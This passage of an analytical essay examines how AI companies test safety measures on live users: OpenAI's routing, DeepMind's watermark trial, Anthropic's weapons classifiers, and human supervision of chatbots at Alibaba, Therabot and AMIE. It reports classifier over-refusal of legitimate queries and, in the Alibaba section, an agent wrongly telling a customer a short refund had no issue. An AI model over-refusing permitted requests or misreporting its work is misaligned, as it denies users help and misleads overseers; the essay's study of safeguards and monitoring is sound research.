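That is a good reason for a field trial, but OpenAI has not described a control group or said which outcomes it planned to measure. Comparing routed messages with other messages would reveal little, because the router selects people who are already in difficulty. If the router scores each message and switches models above a set threshold, OpenAI could instead compare how people just above and just below the threshold fared afterwards, since the two groups are nearly alike. This would show what the switch did in borderline cases, where its value is most in doubt, without withholding help from anyone in obvious danger.

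OpenAI changed the safeguard after about a week. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and began sending sensitive messages to that model. The company said the updated model handled them as well as the reasoning model did.

### The October figures

On 27 October, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The main reported result was a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. The three kinds of measurement behind this result did not all use the same baseline.

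| Type of conversation | Fall in poor responses in live use (OpenAI's estimate, against GPT-5 of 15 August) | Fall in poor responses found by clinicians (against GPT-4o) | Share of good responses in automated tests (GPT-5, August to October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

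The clinicians' grades are probably the most informative. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the consensus was real but limited. The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and the company does not mention whether they knew which model had written each response.

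Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it exaggerates progress because results on cases chosen for past failures will usually improve partly by chance. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. In the psychosis and mania category, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. Since the clinicians used a different baseline, the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the graders.

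The live estimates are closest to what users experienced, but they compare one period with another. Between August and October, OpenAI also introduced routing and expanded access to crisis hotlines, and the mix of users may have changed. The figures can't show whether routing helped, or by how much. The post also doesn't give the starting rate in live use, so a 65% fall could be a drop from 10% of these responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

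The responses probably improved by OpenAI's standards, since all three measurements agree. But OpenAI wrote those standards and trained the model to meet them. A good response is a far better proxy for users' wellbeing than a thumbs-up, but the figures don't measure whether anyone sought help or came to harm. They also leave out the harm from false alarms, such as when a grieving user wants to talk to a familiar model and is routed to a different one.

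### Acting without asking

The best argument for routing people without their consent is that some of them were in danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 500 million weekly users, that is 750,000 people a week. The company was already facing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Someone in a manic episode would struggle to evaluate a consent form. Emergency medicine has the same problem, and US rules allow some emergency trials to enrol patients who can't consent, under strict conditions that include telling the public beforehand.

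OpenAI could add that it was repairing a faulty product. It had good reason to think the reasoning model was safer, and Meyer's defence of company experiments would apply if OpenAI could reasonably have given that model to everyone.

The first objection to safety routing is that redirecting ordinary emotional messages overrides the choices of many competent adults in order to reach a few who are in crisis. Switching models may also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should not cut off access to a model without warning unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm, because people form strong bonds with these systems. Willison made a similar point about users who rely on a model for life advice and suddenly lose it. OpenAI had evidence that the new responses were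 safer on its tests, but much less evidence about how an attached user would react to the change.

Urgency seems to justify switching models without asking when someone shows signs of acute distress, but it does little to excuse not telling users about the switching. More than three weeks passed between the September announcement and the first reports of switching, long enough to add a notice in the app and a label on each rerouted reply. A label might make a distressed person feel rejected, so it would need careful wording, but leaving users to discover the switch also damaged their trust. The argument for denying people an opt-out also weakens as the router's scope widens. OpenAI could have offered an opt-out for merely emotional topics and kept the override for emergencies.

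Urgency also becomes a weaker argument over time, because a company gains the chance to evaluate what it did in a hurry. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so users could no longer ask to stay with either. In May OpenAI described a further safeguard, in which a specialised model writes short notes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. In its release notes up to 28 May 2026, OpenAI reported neither results from the routing test nor an end to it, although the 120-day programme should have finished at the end of 2025.

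## Watermarks and safety filters tested on production traffic

OpenAI never described a comparison group for its routing test. Google DeepMind used one in 2024 when it tested an invisible watermark on about 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini, and it published the results. Anthropic has since measured a safety filter on traffic from its assistant Claude without letting the filter block anyone. Companies with this much traffic can measure common outcomes very precisely, but they have much more trouble measuring harms that happen once in 100,000 conversations or that nobody records.

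### Twenty million responses

The watermark, SynthID-Text, lets anyone with a secret key check whether Gemini probably wrote a text. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, usually choosing from several acceptable candidates. SynthID-Text picks one by running a tournament that scores them with the key. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* gives the example of a sentence that begins "my favorite tropical fruit is". "Mango" and "banana" get many entries in the tournament and "lychee" gets one or two, so a likely word usually wins, but the key influences which one. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores, and if they are high across a long passage, the text probably came from Gemini.

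A watermark could help teachers and social media sites spot AI text that someone passes off as their own. But watermarking steers the model's choice of words, which could make its answers worse. To test this, DeepMind sent live prompts at random to either the ordinary Gemini or a version that added the watermark, and compared how often users gave each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings did not differ significantly. In a smaller experiment, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, and again showed no significant preference. The researchers published both results in *Nature* in October 2024.

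This is close to an ideal use of a live trial. Random routing made the groups comparable, and users could not tell which version they had because the mark is invisible. The trial is unlikely to have found "no significant difference" only because it was too small. If each version produced 10 million responses and users gave a thumbs-up to 1% of them, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change from 1% to 1.0125%.

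Ratings were also a better outcome measure here than they had been for GPT-4o, because flattery can raise a chatbot's ratings while harming its users, and there is no obvious way for a watermark to do the same.

### What the average leaves out

A precise average can still hide a problem that affects a few users. Programmers are the most likely example, because code often allows only one correct next word, which leaves a watermark few choices to influence. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two publicly downloadable models. On ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. The detector did little better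 than chance on code, so programmers may have been getting slightly worse code with a watermark that could not be reliably detected.

Suppose 5% of Gemini's responses contained code and the watermark cut the thumbs-up rate for those responses from 1% to 0.9%. The overall rate would fall by only 0.005 percentage points, which the trial would probably have missed. An analyst who compared only the 500,000 code responses in each group would almost certainly have seen the drop. DeepMind may have done this analysis, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google reported its live results only in aggregate and that nobody outside the company has replicated them. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, also cautions that a confidence interval for an average does not guarantee anything about the next individual item.

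The ratings also measure only whether users minded the watermark, not whether it works. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researchers acknowledged that it works best on long, open-ended answers and becomes less reliable after someone rewrites or translates the text. A false match could also hurt someone who has never used Gemini, such as a student wrongly accused of cheating, which has already happened with other detection tools. Ratings from Gemini's users would not capture that harm.

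### Could a committee waive consent for a watermark?

A company running this trial would not normally need an ethics committee's approval, but the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent are still a useful test. The watermark probably meets the first condition, minimal risk, because the worst likely outcome for a user is a slightly weaker answer.

It is less clear that asking users would have been impracticable. A company can tell every user that some answers may carry an invisible mark. Any suspicion then affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair, and users who object can leave. Labelling individual answers would have spoiled the experiment, because people who know that an answer carries a watermark may well rate it lower. Users can object strongly to watermarks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that all new Claude models would watermark their text, using a method based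 on SynthID-Text and with no way to opt out. Users complained that this would ruin code, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

The committee would also have to find that the trial does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, which depends on how the company manages its keys. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company could detect this. A committee could ask to inspect the keys and ask how long the company will keep them, because an essay written during the trial remains identifiable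 for as long as someone holds the key.

This trial would now be harder to run in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, so leaving a control group's output unmarked could break the law. The company might have to compare two kinds of marking instead.

### A filter that refused nobody

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that scan users' prompts and Claude's replies and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate the filters' training examples.

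Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their first prototype filter was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They then tested an improved filter for chemical weapons content on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the site's free and paying users. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The test used a sample of real traffic and was not a randomised trial on live users.

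Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of this work, describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant. That is a little misleading as reassurance, because a filter that can only block things will not make refusals rarer, and what matters is how many it adds. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If the filter caused all of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, or 2,000 to 6,000 extra refusals a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

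Anthropic tested the next version in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. The detector needs very little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made, while the second classifier needs more. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter adds about 1% to the computation required, based on traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.0. Using little computation helps safety as well as profit, because a company is more likely to keep such a filter switched on.

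Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries. If each had five, and each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.25% of conversations would contain a refusal. The filters also covered different subjects. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison in the same paper. Their version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system cut refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost much more to run.

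Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals. The true rate is probably close to that limit if dangerous requests are very rare.

### Counting a wrong refusal as a harm

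A shadow deployment comes close to meeting the waiver conditions by design. It leaves every answer unchanged, so the main risk is to privacy, and the company can reduce that risk by limiting who sees the flagged conversations. Asking for consent would skew the sample, because people seeking chemical weapons are unlikely to volunteer. The company could still mention such tests in a notice to all users. It should decide in advance what staff will do if they see in the log that someone is planning an attack.

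In a live trial, the same filter would affect real users. If a system receives a million queries a day, a 1% rollout would cover 10,000 of them, and the filter would refuse about five, or 150 a month. Most of these refusals would be a nuisance, but a few might matter a great deal. A parent whose child has swallowed pesticide may ask a question that resembles a request about poisons, and a refusal could delay help.

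These refusals would also fall unevenly. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so chemists, students and farm workers would bear most of the burden of a trial that protects everyone, which raises a concern under the Belmont principle of justice. An average across all traffic would not show this disparity, so a committee might ask for the refusal rate among chemistry questions alone, with its own stopping rule.

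Letting users decline the filter would defeat its purpose, so a waiver of consent for a live trial would depend on keeping the risk minimal and telling people afterwards. The refusal message could explain that an automatic filter made the decision, offer a quick human review, and give the number of a poison centre or emergency service. Adding this information takes little effort and reaches exactly the people the trial has affected.

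### How many conversations a rare harm takes

Even a large trial that records no serious harm cannot rule it out. By the 3/*n* rule, zero harms in a million independent conversations are compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million, or 3,000 harms in a billion conversations.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Chat companies can easily say how many users they studied and for how long, but usually not how thoroughly they looked, because most serious harms happen after the user has closed the app.

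Many harms also occur without the measure under test, so some are likely to appear in a trial even if the measure is harmless. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned with a group of 1,250 patients. Finding no liver problems in that group would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the planners expected about 16 cases in such a population anyway, so they added a control group. Chatbot trials face the same problem, because some users will be in suicidal crisis whatever the company does.

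With a control group, the number of conversations needed depends on the two rates being compared:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the harm rates without and with the measure. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a monitor cuts a harm from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 200,000, the formula gives about 4.7 million conversations per group. The control group would suffer about 47 harms and the monitored group about 24, so the monitor could have protected roughly 24 people in the control group.

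The number of conversations needed rises steeply as the harm gets rarer, but the number of avoidable harms stays the same. The table assumes that the measure halves the harm and that the company splits a million conversations a day evenly between the groups.

| Harm rate without the measure | Conversations per group | Length of trial | Avoidable harms in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 2 hours | 24 |
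| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 9 days | 24 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 94 days | 24 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.7 billion | 26 years | 24 |

Whether 24 avoidable harms are acceptable depends on how serious they are. Few people would object to 24 bad recipes, but 24 deaths would be intolerable, and some harms are too large to risk even once. The case for running the trial is that the company will use the result many times. Halving a rate of 1 in 100,000 prevents 5,000 harms in every billion conversations, and without a comparison the company may keep a measure that prevents none. This argument holds only while there is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which arm of the trial is better.

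Putting only 10% of users in the control group reduces avoidable harms from about 24 to about 17, but the trial then needs about 3.3 million control conversations and takes 33 days instead of nine. A more effective monitor reduces them more. If it prevents 90% of harms, roughly 1.1 million conversations per group are enough, with about ten avoidable harms.

All these figures assume the company recognises every harm and never counts one by mistake. In practice it would probably use an automatic detector. Suppose the detector finds every real harm but raises a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 conversations. It would then count about 110 apparent harms per million conversations in the control group and 105 in the monitored group. Finding that difference takes about 67 million conversations per group, 14 times as many as before. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings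 of investigating safety signals*, describe the same problem in drug research, where random errors in classifying side effects tend to hide real ones.

They also warn that investigators find more harm in whichever group they watch more closely. A monitor creates this bias by itself, since it records dangerous conversations only where it is running. The company can avoid the bias by running the same detector silently in the control group, but it then knows about people in danger whom it is not helping, so it needs a rule for when to intervene.

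### When one user has a hundred conversations

The formula also treats conversations as independent, although the same person may have hundreds. Someone in a long crisis can account for many harmful conversations, while most users have none. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same user. With 100 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, so the trial of the monitor would need about 28 million conversations per group, from 280,000 users.

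A correlation of 0.05 is substantial for a rare harm. If one of a user's conversations is harmful, each of the others has about a 5% chance of being harmful too, compared with 1 in 100,000 for conversations in general. The 0.05 is only illustrative, and a company would have to estimate the real correlation from its own records. Clustering also makes it less reassuring to observe zero events. A million conversations from such users carry about as much information as 168,000 independent ones, so the upper limit on the rate of harm rises from 3 per million to about 18 per million.

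A company could reduce this problem by randomly assigning conversations instead of users, because the same people would then appear in both groups. DeepMind did something similar when it routed individual prompts, which makes sense for a watermark because a mark in one answer probably has little effect on how someone rates the next. It would not work for a filter, because a user whose request was blocked could open new conversations until one was assigned to the control group. A trial of a filter or monitor usually has to randomize by user, and sometimes by workplace or school if people share accounts or advice.

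### Checking the results early

A company that expects avoidable harms should watch the results as they arrive. But checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, because at any check chance alone may push the difference between the groups past the threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks continuously is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, even if none exists.

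Anytime-valid methods keep the false alarm rate under control however often someone checks the results. They can be understood as a series of bets. In a trial with two equal groups, an analyst starts with $1 and bets, before each new harm, that it will occur in the control group. Her money is multiplied by 4/3 if it does and by 2/3 if it occurs in the monitored group. These odds suit a monitor that halves the number of harms, since two-thirds of harms would then occur in the control group.

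If the monitor does nothing, each harm is equally likely to fall in either group, so the average multiplier is 1 and the analyst can't expect to make money. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%. This limits the false alarm rate even if she checks after every harm and declares success as soon as she reaches $20. Statisticians call her running total an e-process. If eight of the first ten harms fall in the control group, she has $4.44, which is suggestive but not enough. If the monitor halves the harm, she will need about 53 harms on average, but an unlucky trial could take much longer, so the team should decide beforehand when it will give up.

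She can place a second series of bets that the monitor is making things worse. Stopping a harmful trial too early is usually better than stopping it too late, so she might stop when this total reaches $10, which allows a false alarm rate of up to 10%. In both series she should count each user only once, because otherwise one person's crisis could produce a run of wins that looks like strong evidence.

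Zhou and colleagues designed their method for a different task, in which auditors search for groups of prompts that an AI system handles badly. They could sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. Before exposing any users, a company might use this kind of audit to find out whether a filter works badly for chemists or a watermark damages code. The audit is fast because it targets cases where failures are likely to be common. No statistical method can be that fast for a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

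### Incident reports after release

Some harms will appear only after the company has released the measure to everyone and no longer has a control group. The company then depends largely on incident reports from users, families, doctors and journalists. These reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of incident reports depends on how risky a system is, how much people use it, and how likely they are to notice and report a problem. For example, if a new safeguard halves a harm from 10 to 5 per million conversations while use doubles from one billion to two billion conversations, the number of harms stays at 10,000. If press attention also raises the share of harms that people report from 0.2% to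 0.6%, reports triple from 20 to 60, and the safeguard appears to have failed.

Better records would require what California has for self-driving cars. Every company testing them on the state's public roads must report collisions, and the state also has their mileage, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. Most other AI incidents reach public databases through the press. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in one such database. The average delay before a report was 170 days, and 57% of months had no incidents. They concluded that statistical models alone could not establish the level of risk from such data. They recommend that expert panels use the models to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established, much as public health agencies do with incomplete disease counts.

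For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to miles driven is the number of conversations. Companies know this number but need not publish it in a form that can be matched to the incidents. A useful report would give it for each version of the system, along with the number of serious harms and how the company looked for them. The company also needs to keep its record of which users were in which group. If reports were delayed as long as they are for self-driving cars, most reports from a 30-day trial would arrive months after it ended. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the person harmed had been using the safeguard.

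## Human supervision of live chatbots at Alibaba and in the Therabot trial

A person watching a chatbot at work can interrupt it, whereas incident reports usually reach a company long after the harm. Two randomised trials that ended a day apart in August 2024 relied on this kind of supervision. The Chinese company Alibaba ran one as a company experiment on its shopping site Taobao, where customer-service workers supervised an AI agent. Their supervision was part of the product being tested. Researchers at Dartmouth, a US university, ran the other as a clinical trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, and clinicians read its replies mainly to protect the participants.

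### How Alibaba's workers took over

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba randomly chose 647 remote gig workers on piece rates. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the agent, while a control group of 345 answered every chat themselves. The study covers 680,676 chats, including two weeks of earlier data.

The agent was built on a large language model and handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. It identified the problem from the customer's order and chat history, asked questions, and followed Alibaba's standard procedures to a solution. Each chat had an assigned worker who could watch it on a separate screen. Since workers typically had about three chats open at once, two algorithms also monitored the agent's chats. One checked for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests that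 the agent couldn't handle. Either algorithm could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also take over unprompted. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

In one example, a customer paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest of the money.

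Workers took over and finished 7,541 of the agent's 11,507 chats, or about two-thirds. The algorithms triggered roughly four in five of those takeovers.

### What the takeovers achieved

On the standardised problems, chats in the supervised group were about 15% shorter than in the control group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days. They estimated a rise of 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 5.2), so a meaningful increase remains possible. When they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 percentage points.

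Ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points, on the chats that the same workers handled without the agent, apparently because workers with less to do switched between chats less often. Quality across all chats did not change significantly, which hid the drop in ratings for the agent's chats.

To find out when takeovers helped, the researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar chat from the control group. They matched on factors including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

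| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's matched chats | Change in duration | Change in customers returning within a week | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (not significant at the 5% level) | −0.52 |
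| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | no significant change | −0.86 |

The durations here differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. They report that the agent's solo chats were 64.6% shorter, but a coefficient of −0.646 means a fall of about 48%.

Handing over requests beyond the agent's abilities seems to have worked well. These requests were probably harder than the average matched chat, yet the customers were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, though they had to wait longer.

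The comparison for frustrated customers probably exaggerates the damage. The agent's chats in this row all involve angry customers, while the matched chats only began in a similar way. If 9% of customers get angry whoever answers them, only about 9% of the customers in the matched chats would have become angry. The agent's chats would then get worse ratings even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

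Wang and colleagues think workers gave up on these customers because the algorithm alerted the workers too late. The workers did put in somewhat less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in other takeovers. Takeovers before the algorithm raised an alarm had better results, but workers may have chosen chats they could still save. Alibaba could test Wang and colleagues' explanation by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover.

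The most worrying result is that ratings fell by 0.86 even in chats where nobody stepped in. These chats had gone smoothly enough to avoid a takeover, so the selection should have favoured the agent. Weighted by the number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total drop. The agent seems to have solved these customers' problems about as often as a person would, and Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style. Neither the algorithms nor the workers reacted to most of the dissatisfaction. A safety trial could miss problems in the same way if it counted only those its supervisors noticed.

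### Workers and customers as subjects

Wang and colleagues mention no ethics review, no consent from workers or customers, and no notice to either group of the trial. They also don't say whether customers knew they might be talking to an AI. They write that failed attempts by the agent could make customers doubt "the identity or competence of the service provider", which suggests that some customers had to guess whether they were.

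If the Common Rule had applied, the customers and the workers would probably both have counted as human subjects. An ethics committee might have waived consent for the customers, since for most of them the likely harm was a slow or irritating answer about an order. A waiver would have been harder to justify for the workers. Alibaba changed their jobs and logged their clicks and typing, and the researchers had a language model score how much empathy and initiative they showed. Asking the 647 workers for consent would have been easy, since the company already paid them. But asking might not have been enough, because someone who depends on a platform for income may not feel free to refuse. A committee would probably have wanted an assurance that refusing, or scoring badly, would not affect anyone's work.

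The pay rules created another problem. For the standardised problems, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, whether the worker or the agent finished them, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats. If the agent's chats earned no bonus, workers didn't lose money when the agent annoyed a customer, which seems fair, but they also had no financial reason to work hard at rescuing the chat.

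Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the trial ended. It was too early to know how many of the last customers would return within seven days, so the company must have decided on the launch with partial results or none.

### Therabot's volunteers

The Therabot trial looked much more like ordinary medical research. The US trial registry lists it as *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, with a start in March 2024 and completion on 30 August. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that the team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. After screening them for depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, the team randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The chatbot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and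 they could keep using it for another four. All the participants had volunteered for a study, and only seven withdrew or dropped out.

Depression symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the average score fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. This figure does not subtract the improvement on the waiting list, which was about half as large as the Therabot group's after eight weeks. Therabot also reduced anxiety and concerns about weight more than waiting did.

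The waiting list is a weak comparison because it doesn't control for participants' expectations. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* points out that the trial was not blinded and that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. The volunteers may also have been unusually open to AI.

### Reading the replies

Trained clinicians and researchers read Therabot's replies after it had sent them, so participants received bad replies before the reviewers saw them. When the reviewers found a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice, they contacted the participant to correct it. They did this 13 times.

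A separate program scanned participants' messages for signs of crisis. When it found any, the app displayed a flashing button for reaching emergency services or a crisis line, and a team member called or texted the participant, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Therabot kept responding throughout, even to people who refused further help. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Hepburn that cutting off the conversation could itself lead to serious harm.

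About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. If it answered each message once, it sent about 26,000 replies, and staff corrected one in 2,000. That is encouraging, provided the reviewers noticed most of the errors. The 15 safety interventions are harder to interpret because they can't be fairly compared with the waiting list. People on the list had no chats for staff to read, so the team would have been less likely to hear about a crisis there.

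### A doctor in every conversation

Google more closely supervised AMIE, an experimental chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients gave informed consent and then chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. One of seven trained doctors watched each chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight.

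The doctors had instructions to interrupt the chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI was causing significant distress, if they thought the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat they recorded whether they had interrupted it and why.

Written criteria make it more likely that seven supervisors will act alike, and the records show how often someone stepped in before harm occurred. These near misses are useful because a small trial without serious harm reveals little about rare harms. If the doctors interrupt five of 100 chats and four of the five involve chest pain, the developers learn where the chatbot is dangerous without anyone being hurt.

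AMIE's criteria are for stopping a single conversation. A trial also needs a rule for stopping the whole study, which could be based on the number of near misses. The team might agree beforehand to pause the study after three interruptions for clinical harm in the first 50 chats and have a safety monitoring board review the interruptions.

After a near miss, nobody knows what would have happened next. A cautious doctor may have interrupted a chat that was about to go well. The team could let the chatbot write its next reply without sending it, as in a shadow deployment, and ask other doctors to judge it. The team would then learn whether the interruption prevented a mistake, but not how the patient would have responded to the reply.

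### When supervisors stop noticing

Supervision on this scale is expensive. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds to check a reply, checking a million conversations a day with ten replies each would take about 42,000 hours a day, or more than 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A large service can afford this only for a small trial or for conversations that an algorithm selects. When an algorithm selects them, the supervisors depend on it to detect problems.

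Supervisors' attention may also fade. People can come to trust a system too much (automation bias) or start ignoring its warnings after too many false ones (alert fatigue). In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm assisted people, and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm.

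In a hypothetical example, supervisors catch 50 of every 100 dangerous chats without help and 80 on their first day with an alert system. Two months later, after many false alarms, they catch 60, so habituation has reduced the benefit from 30 to 10. If the alerts fail that day and the supervisors catch only 40, they have become worse at the job than they would have been without ever having alerts. A trial as short as Alibaba's, which lasted 17 days, would measure the initial improvement of 30 but miss the habituation and the loss of skill.

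Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can separate these effects. Some supervisors have the alerts throughout, some never do, and others gain or lose them on staggered, randomly assigned dates. On any given day, researchers can compare supervisors who have just received the alerts with those who have had them for weeks. Wang and Baiocchi warn against randomising individual decisions, since a supervisor's experience with alerts in one chat can affect how she handles the next. They assume that the algorithm recommends a single decision and does not change during the trial. An alert advising a supervisor to take over a chat roughly fits that description, although a company might want to update the alerts during the trial.

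Wang, Zhu and colleagues also ask whether supervisors should supervise full time. Full-time supervisors might spot trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with angry customers and might lose touch with ordinary service work. Alibaba's trial can't show which arrangement is better, because all its supervisors did both jobs.

### The group that neither trial had

Neither trial had a group that used the chatbot without supervision. Alibaba compared a supervised agent with human workers, and Dartmouth compared a supervised chatbot with a waiting list. The results therefore show the combined effect of the software and its supervisors. A company that released Therabot without the staff would be selling a product the trial had not tested. Some of Therabot's benefit may have come from participants knowing that a clinician would call in an emergency.

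An unsupervised group would be hard to justify in a trial for people with depression. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Researchers could instead compare two defensible levels of supervision. Both groups might keep the crisis button and emergency calls, while clinicians read the chatbot's replies to one group within minutes and to the other at the end of the day. If the slower review did not lead to more harm, the team could cautiously reduce supervision further in a later trial. In customer service, where the stakes are usually lower, a small unsupervised group might be acceptable if customers could always ask for a person.

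### Telling people at least

Some supervised trials will qualify for a waiver of consent. Perni, Lehmann and Bitterman (2023) argued in *Nature Medicine* that patients should at least be told when a trial uses their data in an AI system that may affect their care. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, a summary of their argument, explains that patients often can't see that AI is involved, so a waiver could make them unwitting participants. They accept that many AI trials will qualify for a waiver, but think the risks of medical AI, including how doctors respond to it, are still too poorly understood for researchers not to tell patients about its use.

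Many patients seem to agree. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* cites a survey in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to know. Consent forms may not tell them enough. JMIR's *Decoding Informed Consent* reports that Su and colleagues examined the consent documents of 114 registered trials involving AI and found significant gaps in transparency and readability.

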